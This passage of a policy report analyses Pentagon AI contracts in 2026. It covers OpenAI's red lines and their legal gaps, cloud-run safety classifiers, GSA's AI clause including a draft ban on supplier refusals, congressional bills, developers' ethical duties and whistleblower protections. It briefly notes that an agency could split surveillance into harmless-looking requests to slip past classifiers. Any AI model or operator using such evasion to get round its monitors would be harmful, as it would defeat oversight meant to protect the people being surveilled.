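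A developer that wants to keep a limit should therefore raise it before the military installs the model. At that stage the Pentagon can buy from someone else, and would find it much harder to argue that it needs to remove a risk from its systems. Even an agreed limit is not secure, because the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's limits before it demanded that the company drop them.

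## OpenAI's agreement and the government's standard AI terms

Anthropic refused a clause that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes. OpenAI agreed to the same clause on 27 February 2026, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, in a deal to put its models on classified networks. OpenAI said it had still kept limits much like Anthropic's. That claim depends partly on the contract's wording and partly on OpenAI's control of the software.

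### What the published terms forbid

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) appeared the next day, with extracts from the contract. It lists three "red lines", which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. On 2 March the company added two sentences on surveillance.

| Subject | What the term forbids | What it leaves open |
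|---|---|---|
| General use | Unlawful use | "Operational requirements" and "safety and oversight protocols", which the Pentagon can largely set |
| Autonomous weapons | Letting the model "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | When Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | Letting the model take a decision that the same rules reserve for a person | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
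| Testing | Deploying AI in autonomous systems without the testing described in Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023 | Whether a later directive would replace this one |
| Intelligence work | Handling private information in breach of the Fourth Amendment and other listed rules | Whatever those rules permit |
| Monitoring Americans | "Unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | Monitoring under some constraint |
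| Domestic policing | Law enforcement, unless the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the army's role in policing) and other laws permit it | The legal exceptions |
| Surveillance, added 2 March | Intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies | Unintended collection, and the effect of the words "consistent with applicable laws" |

One of OpenAI's red lines is that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where some rule requires human control. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could argue that a weapon had passed every required test and review and needed no further human control. The contract would then allow an OpenAI model to direct it. The contract's term on high-stakes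 decisions has the same gap.

The original surveillance terms were also weak. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that words such as "unconstrained" were "not a complete prohibition" and left the company's leaders some "optionality". *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports her comments and those of Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, who wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo saying it complied with the rules OpenAI lists.

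The wording added on 2 March is much stronger because it covers the purchased data that had worried Amodei. Under it, the Pentagon "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with personal data bought from companies. On its natural reading, the term forbids something the law allows, as Anthropic's limits did. Most of the early criticism concerned the first version, so it now applies less to the surveillance terms than to the weapons terms, where OpenAI announced no change.

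Some doubt remains about the addition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. In September OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected the red lines, but its statement did not mention purchased data. OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but that promise is not in the contract language OpenAI published.

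### Whether today's rules are locked in

The Pentagon can change its own directives without asking Congress. OpenAI says such changes would not matter, because the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote on X that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

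Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, an article for the AI company Answer.AI, that the published wording does not fix the law at a particular date. "Lawful" normally means lawful when someone acts. The sentence about Directive 3000.09 describes what the directive requires, but in their view it does not make the directive part of the contract. Parties can use a freezing clause to fix the law explicitly, but OpenAI published no such clause. These clauses occur mainly in international investment agreements, and experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted could not recall one in US government procurement.

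Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the government cannot sign away its power to change the law. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, which left some of the merged banks insolvent. The banks' contracts had required them to comply with all applicable laws and regulations, and the Supreme Court took this to include laws passed later. Howard and Versweyveld conclude that OpenAI's similar phrase, "consistent with applicable law", must also cover later changes in the law.

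However, the banks won in *Winstar*. The Court held that Congress could change the rules, but that the government was liable for damages for breaking its promise about the accounting treatment. The case therefore helps OpenAI wherever it has a specific promise from the Pentagon. Even if Congress repealed every restriction on surveillance, the Pentagon could still keep a promise not to use OpenAI's model for it. In their other main case, *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the free lifetime rail passes they had accepted to settle an injury claim, because Congress had since banned free passes. But a law that merely permits more surveillance would not make it illegal to honour a contractual limit.

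Howard and Versweyveld's argument from the wording is much better than their argument from the Constitution. The Pentagon could promise to keep following the 2023 directive, but the published terms do not clearly include that promise.

Tillipman is more cautious. In Washington Technology, she finds "limited support" for OpenAI's reading in the date attached to Directive 3000.09, which suggests the parties had a particular version in mind. She thinks the answer depends on unpublished contract language, such as a clause adopting the rules "as in effect on" a certain day. If the contract has such a clause, OpenAI has a real restriction that goes beyond current law.

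Even then, the date appears only in the sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers just to "Department policy". The years in the surveillance laws, such as 1947 for the National Security Act, are part of their names, and Congress has amended those laws many times since. If the Pentagon dropped a requirement for human control in 2027, OpenAI might be able to insist on the 2023 testing standards, but the published text would give it little basis for insisting on human control.

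Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. Tillipman points out that OpenAI could not normally go to court over the Fourth Amendment rights of people the Pentagon had spied on. But if the same conduct also breaks the contract, OpenAI can complain on its own behalf.

Other lawyers doubted that the first version restricted the Pentagon much. Charlie Bullock noted that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it likes. Rozenshtein told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI might know its red lines were "fake" and have written the contract for "PR coverage", or might sincerely understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Mulligan's post makes the second explanation more likely, but OpenAI's understanding would be little use in a dispute unless the Pentagon shared it or the contract's wording expressed it.

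### Control of the running model

OpenAI's better argument is technical. The company says that it provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates the safety stack itself, and keeps security-cleared staff "in the loop". It contrasts this with rivals that removed safeguards and relied on usage policies, which fairly describes Anthropic's position. Anthropic had firmer contractual limits than OpenAI but much weaker means of detecting a breach.

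| | OpenAI, running the service | Anthropic, after handing Claude over |
|---|---|---|
| Checking requests | Its classifiers can examine them as they arrive | A monitor scores them, but the company sees neither the requests nor the scores |
| Blocking requests | The safety stack can do it | Only refusals trained into the model can do it |
| Changing the safeguards | At any time, by OpenAI's account | Only in a new version, which the Pentagon tests and installs |
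| Stopping the service | Probably possible | Impossible for models already delivered |

The difference matters most after something goes wrong, because a supplier that runs its own service has at least a chance of finding out whether its model was involved. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

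The ban on "edge" deployment, meaning on devices such as drones, protects less than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so a cloud service could not power one. But an anonymous source told The Verge that much of the work that leads to a strike, such as identifying and tracking a target, runs on large models in the cloud. So an OpenAI model could help choose the target while a smaller program on the drone fired the weapon. The ban restricts surveillance even less, because anyone analysing that much surveillance data would almost have to do it in the cloud, according to the same source, whose comments Glover relays.

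Classifiers can recognise a request to compile a file on a named person more easily than they can tell whether that person is American, whether a court has approved the search, or what the analyst will do with the answer. An agency could also divide a large surveillance project into small requests that look harmless. OpenAI can detect some breaches of its red lines, but its claim that its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses them seems too strong.

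The cleared staff could fill some of these gaps, because they can ask what a request is for. A contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, confirms that OpenAI will embed engineers with the military. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. But the amendment describes their job as helping government employees set up and use the system. An engineer assigned to make the model useful to a command is poorly placed to police how that command uses it. Secrecy rules would also stop the engineer from telling uncleared colleagues about a suspected breach.

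The government completely redacted a section of the amendment headed "System Oversight". The papers The Intercept had received from Google's and xAI's agreements contained no such section, but they did not include those companies' deals for classified networks. The heading suggests that OpenAI negotiated something on oversight, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI oversees the military's use or the military oversees OpenAI's system.

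OpenAI's last safeguard is the right to end the contract, which it says it could do, "as with any contract", if the government broke the terms. The duty to proceed may not prevent this, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement was an other transaction agreement. Tillipman notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how much notice it must give, whether the government gets time to correct a breach, or how the parties resolve disputes. Because most of the limits refer to existing law, OpenAI would usually have to show that the Pentagon had acted illegally before it could terminate.

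Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon objected to Anthropic and then apparently gave OpenAI much more practical control. Michael feared that a supplier might disable its model during an operation. That fear was technically wrong about Claude, but it would be reasonable about a service that OpenAI runs.

OpenAI's control over its blocking software could also become a legal weakness, because a company that updates such software on a live military system fits the D.C. Circuit's broad definition of a supply chain risk even better than Anthropic did. The Pentagon would have trouble explaining why an arrangement it had agreed to had become a threat, but it had also agreed to Anthropic's limits before treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

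### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Suppose an intelligence officer asks an OpenAI model to rank 200 sites for possible airstrikes. The request is lawful because a commander will review every strike, but a classifier meant to catch autonomous targeting blocks it.

The Pentagon would point to its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, which would mean little if the supplier could remove uses by adjusting a filter. The contract also mentions "operational requirements", and the officer has such a requirement.

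OpenAI would answer that permission to use a product is not a promise that the product will do everything, just as a customer's right to drive a lorry on any public road does not oblige the manufacturer to remove the speed limiter. The contract also makes use subject to safety protocols, and OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over the safety stack. Mulligan's account of the talks, in a LinkedIn post that Glover quotes, would support this position. She wrote that the Pentagon had told OpenAI to build the model however it wanted and "refuse whatever requests you want", so long as OpenAI did not use a usage policy to govern military operations.

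That account may be true of the final talks, but the earlier request for "minimal refusal rates", which Biddle uncovered, shows that officials tried to influence how the model behaved. If OpenAI got that wording removed, as it says, this is some evidence that it could resist such requests.

Based on the published text, OpenAI has the slightly better argument, because the contract permits uses without promising results. But the phrase "full discretion" comes from OpenAI's description of the agreement, not from the contract extracts. An unpublished term letting the Pentagon override filters would settle the dispute in the government's favour. So would a duty to adjust filters on request, which Google reportedly accepted.

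The request stays blocked until OpenAI changes the classifier, regardless of the contract's terms. Unlike a supplier with only a contractual limit, OpenAI therefore has time to discuss the problem. This advantage may not last long, because the Pentagon can move the work to another developer or threaten OpenAI with the penalties it used against Anthropic.

### Reactions and later changes

The deal was unpopular with the public and some of OpenAI's staff. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300% in the following days, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the published extract was "obviously just 'all lawful use'" followed by "window dressing". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the army, told Howard and Versweyveld he thought Gao's interpretation was right.

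Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed" and admitted that its announcement looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He then approached Michael, and the additional surveillance terms followed. Despite these terms, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics and consumer hardware at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She said that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

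Public pressure improved OpenAI's terms within three days, even though the company had already signed. The Pentagon had just lost one supplier and had a strong interest in keeping another.

OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. Google's reported terms in April were looser, so OpenAI's contract did not become a minimum standard. The Pentagon also planned a working group with the developers and cloud providers to discuss privacy and new AI capabilities. The companies would be able to raise concerns there, but OpenAI did not say that the group could settle disputes or change contracts.

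### The Pentagon's January memorandum

The demand for all lawful uses came from the AI strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. It instructs officials but does not itself change any contract. The clause binds a developer only if the developer signs it, so a company with an existing agreement can refuse, as Anthropic did, though it risks losing the business or worse. In Axios' *AI policy's new power center*, Tillipman said the government needs the AI companies but is "trying to jam a lot of policy" into its dealings with them. The Pentagon is the government's largest technology buyer, so the terms it demands can become de facto rules for the industry.

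A developer that accepts the clause can no longer enforce a usage policy against a lawful use. It is less clear whether the developer can keep its technical safeguards. Tillipman reads the memorandum as covering them, but Mulligan's account suggests that the officials negotiating with OpenAI objected only to usage policies. The developer should therefore make sure the contract states whether its filters and trained refusals may stay in place.

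A clause about permitted uses doesn't settle whether the developer may pause or withdraw a model. A company could agree to allow every lawful use and still negotiate a right to suspend the service if it found a dangerous fault. The Pentagon would probably resist a right the developer could exercise whenever it disliked an operation, but it has less reason to resist one limited to defects in the model, because such defects could endanger its own troops.

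### The General Services Administration's clause

The GSA has been writing a standard AI clause for its government-wide contracts. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than the terms OpenAI published. It gave the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose for the length of the contract. It also provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce an answer because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and that the clause would override any conflicting terms from the supplier.

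The draft banned refusals but did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. The supplier could therefore keep refusals that came from training, but would have to remove similar refusals made by a filter unless the law required them. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) also read the ban as covering filters and guardrails that act when someone uses the model. Under these terms, the officer with the list of 200 sites would have won the argument about the classifier.

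An irrevocable licence would also have made it very hard for a developer to suspend a model. Replacing a model would have been easier. The draft asked suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a new major version, or 15 days with a minor one, before discontinuing the old version. An agency and a supplier could also agree to revise the licence for a particular order, and a developer with enough bargaining power might have used this to restore its limits, order by order.

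After strong objections from industry, GSA published a much milder draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this version limited the licence to the contract's purposes and scope, and to the model's commercially available features. A developer could argue that those features include the safeguards it gives every business customer. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence. By August the large companies were mostly objecting to other terms. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the treatment of open-source AI and to a requirement for "unbiased AI principles".

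GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which let officials use it before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, does not describe an irrevocable licence or a ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's summary of the June draft does not mention such a ban either, so GSA appears to have dropped it. The final clause does require suppliers to report, within seven days, any material change that significantly weakens a model's guardrails, which suggests that GSA does not want the guardrails removed.

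A developer may therefore still be able to restrict a model through the scope of the order and the safeguards built into its ordinary product. A usage policy offers less protection because, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause takes precedence over any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it.

The government may suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the supplier fixed a problem. The terms Will describes give the developer no matching right, and GSA's general rules for software licences already bar suppliers from suspending service unilaterally. A developer that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model would need the agency's consent or a right written into the contract.

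If the government terminates for cause, the final clause caps the supplier's liability for removing the system at 25% of the affected order's value, or $2.5 million on a $10 million order. The cap covers only removal, so the supplier might still have to pay the extra cost of a replacement.

GSA also dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to design and train their models for accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman responded "Hallelujah", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group EFF, said she could not define that phrase. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording left "a little bit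 of room" for an official to coerce a supplier. An official who disliked a model's answers could suspend it without having to prove a breach.

### Bills in Congress

In late April 2026 Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Campaigners were putting their hopes in the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2027 financial year, which committees in both houses planned to consider that summer.

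Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted Congress to pass a "five-second rule" giving a person controlling an AI weapon at least a few seconds to consider each decision, because someone with less time can only rubber-stamp the machine's proposals. The rule would conflict with Michael's missile-defence example if the system had to make many decisions within 90 seconds. The group also wanted Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awarded a contract. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, was pressing for better testing and more openness about the companies' dealings with the Pentagon.

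These proposals would limit what the Pentagon may do or require it to make checks first, but none would give a developer a right to restrict, pause or withdraw a model. A developer that had signed an "any lawful use" clause would still benefit, because a use that Congress banned would no longer be lawful. Under Howard and Versweyveld's reading, which makes it easy for the Pentagon to escape current limits, a new ban would automatically apply to every such contract.

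Representative Davidson tried to amend the Defense Production Act through the defence bill. The proposed changes would make it harder for the government to force developers to supply it, but would not release a developer from a contract it had already signed. The developer's right to suspend an unsafe model would still depend on the terms it had negotiated.

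## What developers owe the state, the public and their own commitments

A contract specifies what a developer must deliver and what it pays if it doesn't. It doesn't determine whether the developer was right to sign, should have spoken up about a fault, or may leave soldiers without a system they depend on. These questions are hard partly because the developer also has obligations to people outside the contract, including those the model may harm and those who believed the developer's published limits.

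### The case for continuing to serve

The developer offered its model voluntarily, took the money and knew that the customer would plan around it. The military then trained people to use the model and let other options lapse. A company that invites this kind of reliance can't break its promise just because keeping it has become uncomfortable. Paying damages doesn't fully repair the harm, since money is no substitute for an officer who needs a working system tonight.

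The best reply is that a promise covers only what the parties agreed. Anthropic had stated its two limits and was willing to keep working within them, so it did not break a promise by declining new terms. The argument is much stronger against a developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause and later objects to a use it could easily have foreseen.

Reliance matters most when lives depend on the service. AFPI argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. A patrol that loses its sensor reports halfway through a mission is in the same danger whatever the supplier's motive. This is a strong objection to a sudden shutdown, but a weak one to refusing a term during negotiations or leaving with months of notice. Concern for lives can also count against continuing to supply a model, because a dangerous fault may kill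 the same soldiers and civilians near them.

Another argument is that elected officials should decide how a country fights. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions. Rozenshtein also asks readers who distrust Trump to imagine a different president in 2029, dealing with an xAI that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. By this reasoning, that president should be free to drop xAI, and the Pentagon should be free to drop Anthropic.

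Rozenshtein, however, concludes only that the company may keep its limits, the government may buy elsewhere, and "neither side gets to conscript the other". A supplier that declines a mission has not decided how the country fights, because the government can still carry out the mission with another product.

The aircraft comparison also blurs the difference between limits on safe use and limits on missions. Lockheed does not choose the F-35's missions, but an aircraft maker does advise on how fast its product can safely fly. Castro (2026) points out in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that contractors in fields such as aerospace routinely impose safety standards, testing requirements and operational limits. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that Claude was too unreliable, which resembles a speed limit. It objected to mass surveillance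 because of the mission itself, and the democratic argument is stronger there. Even so, a vote in Congress has far more democratic authority than an appointed official's reading of a law that Congress passed before the technology existed.

A developer that objects to a contract should decline it at the start. If it waits until the army depends on its product, it gains power over policy that it could never have negotiated openly. But a developer can only act on what it knows at the time, and it may later discover a new fault or find that the customer wants to rewrite the terms. Joseph Rotblat, for example, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb, and left when that reason disappeared. Google has less excuse over Project Nimbus, because its own lawyer warned before the bid that it would have little control.

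### The case for refusing or leaving

A promise to do something seriously wrong, such as a contract to kill someone, is not binding, because nobody had the right to make it. Few disputes over military AI are that clear. In most, the developer's promise still counts, but a strong enough reason can outweigh it. A developer with such a reason may withdraw from the contract, but it still owes the customer notice, help in finding a substitute and perhaps compensation.

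Any company stuck with an unfavourable contract could call it immoral, and looking principled can be good for business. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, so they can instead check whether it published the limit before the dispute, applies it to customers it likes, and accepts significant losses to keep it.

The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers offers some guidance. It requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to be "faithful agents or trustees" of their clients. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and thereby endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The narrower duty to withdraw applies when a client insists on plans or specifications that do not meet applicable engineering standards, and the engineer must then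 also notify the proper authorities.

ACM, the main professional society for computing, takes a similar position. Under its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, members are to treat "the public good" as "the paramount consideration", though ACM warns that the code is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems. The code doesn't rule out weapons work. It allows people to cause harm intentionally if they make sure the harm is ethically justified. Critics object that this leaves the people causing the harm to decide whether it is justified.

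Neither code would have settled the Anthropic dispute. A weapon may protect one public by harming another, and calling public safety "paramount" does not help an engineer choose between them. The NSPE rule on withdrawal also depends on an accepted engineering standard, and there may be none for a language model that helps select targets. NSPE wrote its code for people, not companies, though it notes that people set a company's policies and forbids engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. Many AI researchers belong to neither society, so the codes are only advisory for them.

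A more practical reason to listen to a developer is that it knows its model well. Castro accepts that a company may reasonably judge its technology too unreliable for some battlefield uses. But the developer knows less about the mission than about the model. Suppose a developer finds that its model misidentifies 3% of vehicles, and the army knows that its tired analysts misidentify 5%. Withdrawing the model would then make mistakes more common. The developer therefore has a strong duty to disclose the error rate, but a weaker claim to decide what the army should do about it. The army's tolerance for error should not be decisive either, because the people in the misidentified vehicles never agreed to the risk.

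A developer may also refuse a lawful use because the law is out of date. Rozenshtein observes that Congress wrote existing surveillance law long before AI could monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" now covers much more than it did. According to Castro, the Pentagon's answer is that obeying the law is the government's responsibility and does not need to be built into a supplier's code. People can also honestly disagree about the limits themselves. Rozenshtein notes that AI analysis of public information might reveal genuine threats, and that autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some situations. A developer who argues that the law is out of date should be able to name the gap and the rule that would fill it, because a general feeling that the law lags behind would justify refusing almost anything. Amodei named both when he objected to agencies analysing purchased data.

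### Whether another supplier will step in

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who needs a job and is offered one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue it with more zeal. If only results matter, George should apparently accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do.

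Rozenshtein likewise predicts that if Anthropic holds firm, the government "will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". OpenAI's agreement seems to support this. But refusal can change the outcome, for better or worse, even when a replacement is certain.

Suppose a military would use a developer's model for a harmful purpose for 24 months, and would need six months to install a substitute if the developer refused. If the substitute is equally harmful, refusal prevents a quarter of the harm. If the substitute has weaker safeguards and does a third more harm each month, its 18 months of use cause as much harm as 24 months of the original, so refusal doesn't reduce the total. If the substitute is even more harmful, refusal increases the total.

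Testing the claim of futility therefore requires knowing how long the replacement took, whether it worked as well, what limits came with it, and whether the disputed use went ahead on the same scale. None of this can be inferred from the signing of another contract, and one supplier's departure does not prove that a harmful use stopped. The most useful evidence would be records of the use before and after the change, but a military will usually keep these secret.

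Whether refusal is futile also depends on what other suppliers do. Together they could change a great deal by refusing, even though each can truthfully say that refusing alone would change nothing. Castro mentions a group of companies that pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Such a pledge is harder to sustain among AI developers when one rival can win the whole contract by breaking it, and an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer may also raise antitrust problems.

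On Williams's view, refusing seriously wrong work may be right even if the refusal changes nothing. That is a good answer for a company deciding whether to take part, but a poor defence for one that has told the public its refusal will prevent surveillance.

### Whether staying gives influence

Developers that stay under contract often argue that they can improve the terms, warn officials about faults and keep out a less careful rival. This is plausible, because officials are more likely to listen to engineers whose product they use. But developers also have a financial interest in making this argument, because staying preserves their revenue.

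A company can support the claim that staying gave it influence by naming a contract term or safeguard that was added, or a use that was abandoned, because it stayed. OpenAI's additional wording on surveillance is the best recent example, but it followed a public backlash, so some of the credit belongs to the public. Meetings, advisory seats and friendly officials are weaker evidence, because a company can have access without changing any decisions.

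The concessions a company made to stay also count. If it secures a working group but gives up control of its filters, its influence may have fallen overall. The claim that staying helped is hard to disprove, because an insider can always say things would otherwise have been worse. It would be easier to test if the company's board wrote down in advance what it expected to change, by what date, and at what point it would leave. Staff could then judge the result even if secrecy kept it from the public.

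### Refusing, warning and withdrawing

Refusing a use, reporting a fault and withdrawing a service put very different burdens on the customer, and a developer owes different things in each case. People who argue about these conflicts in public tend to treat every objection as a threat to switch off the model.

| What the developer does | Notice it owes | What it owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a use | Before signing if possible, otherwise as soon as it has decided, and never in the middle of an operation | Continued service for the uses it has accepted |
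| Warns of a fault | At once, in writing, to the people who oversee the contract and the people who use the model | A fix or a workaround, and an honest estimate of how long it will take |
| Withdraws a model in service | As long as the danger allows | An older version or help in moving to a substitute, and support during the change |

A developer that refuses a use need not provide a handover if the customer does not yet depend on that use. The developer should state the limit precisely enough for an officer to apply it without calling the company. If it later learns that the customer has crossed the limit, it should ask for an explanation before acting, because its information may be incomplete.

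The duty to warn is the hardest to escape, because a warning takes nothing away from the customer and the maker may be the only one who knows about the fault. The maker should tell the customer which versions have the fault, when and how often it appears, and what operators can do about it. NSPE also expects engineers to tell a client when they believe a project will not succeed, as Parnas did with missile defence. Secrecy affects who may hear a warning, but it does not excuse withholding one from a customer who already has clearance.

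Withdrawing a model needs the most justification. In the earlier example of the model that invented a second sensor's confirmation of a target, the developer should warn the customer the day it finds the fault. If it can disable the confirmations without breaking the rest of each summary, it should propose that next. Immediate withdrawal makes sense only if running the model for another week is more dangerous than losing it without warning. The developer can't judge that alone, because it doesn't know what the soldiers would use instead.

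If the model works and the objection is moral, the developer can rarely justify an abrupt exit. It might be justified in leaving at once if the customer were using the model for atrocities, because every further day of service would make the company a participant. If the objection is to a disputed policy, the developer can usually give notice and complete a handover, though that may mean supporting a use it dislikes for months.

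### Promises made to the public

People may also rely on a developer's published limits. Researchers may have joined the company because of them, and customers may have chosen its products for the same reason. The public has no way to release a developer from a pledge as a government can release it from a contract. The developer can still change its policy if it has good reasons, but it should announce the change and explain why before acting on it.

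A company is in the worst position when it has made incompatible promises. If it tells the public it will never assist mass surveillance and then signs an unrestricted contract, it has misled someone. If the government knew about the limit when it signed, it has less cause to complain when the company insists on it. If the company hid the conflict or assured officials that the policy would not apply, it can't fairly use the policy as an excuse. Google avoided making conflicting promises by dropping its weapons ban first.

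Secrecy makes a developer's public commitments harder to assess, because a developer with classified contracts may be unable to confirm that it is keeping them. It can at least state that it has such contracts and which of its public policies they override.

### What employees owe and what protects them

An employee has less power than the company and so less responsibility for the contract. One engineer's resignation rarely leaves an army without a service, so an employee who objects to the work can usually leave after ordinary notice and a proper handover. An engineer who stays has other duties, such as refusing to sign a test report that hides a fault, even if managers have already decided to ship the model.

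Confidentiality has limits too. NSPE's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who inspected an occupied apartment building and learned from the client that it had safety violations. The engineer had agreed to keep the findings confidential and did not report the violations. The board held that this was unethical because public safety outweighed the agreement. Classified work is different because disclosing secrets to an unauthorised person can be a crime, so an employee who reports a safety concern involving secrets needs to take it to someone legally allowed to receive them.

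US law provides several. Section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* forbids defence contractors and subcontractors to punish employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing:

- gross mismanagement or waste on a Pentagon contract;
- an abuse of authority, or a breach of law or regulation, related to a contract;
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

The employee must reasonably believe the evidence and take it to one of the recipients the law recognises. These include members of Congress, inspectors general (agencies' internal watchdogs), the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon staff who oversee the contract, law enforcement, the courts, and managers at the company who deal with misconduct, but not journalists.

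Someone who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The department can then order the employer to reinstate the employee with back pay and cover legal costs. If the department denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days, the employee can sue and ask for a jury. The employee needs to show only that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. No employment agreement can waive these rights.

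The law has three gaps that matter for AI. It does not cover the intelligence agencies, or disclosures about those agencies' activities by their contractors' staff, which excludes much of the work where surveillance is a concern. It protects people who report a danger but does not mention people who refuse an order. It also refers to contracts and grants but not to other transaction agreements, which the four developers signed in 2025, so staff who work only under such an agreement may not be protected.

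An employee may also fear something that is neither illegal nor specific enough to count as a danger under the statute. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this problem in an open letter in June 2024. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

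State law helps only some of these employees. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's AI safety law narrowed who is eligible for whistleblower protection. The law's specific protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a danger in other work may not be covered.

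The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would extend protection to employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it.

A bill for contractors' staff has gone further. The version the U.S. Senate (2026) passed on 21 May would protect people who refuse an order to break a law or regulation related to a contract. It would also end the exclusion for intelligence work and deny officials any authority to ask a contractor to carry out a reprisal. The House version, passed in July, leaves out intelligence contractors, according to FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. On 30 November the House debated the Senate's bill but postponed the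 vote after a member objected that too few members were present (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026).

The Senate's definition of a "protected individual" includes contractors and subcontractors as well as their staff. Read literally, it could protect an AI developer that its prime contractor dropped for reporting a danger. It would have done little to protect Anthropic's two limits, because it covers refusals to break the law but not refusals to permit a lawful use.

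A presidential order from November 2026 may discourage disclosures to Congress. Wakeman (2026) reports in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* that contractors must disclose congressional requests and withhold material the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. An executive order can't repeal the statute that protects employees who go to Congress, but employees may hesitate to rely on that protection.

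### Leaving the limits to legislatures

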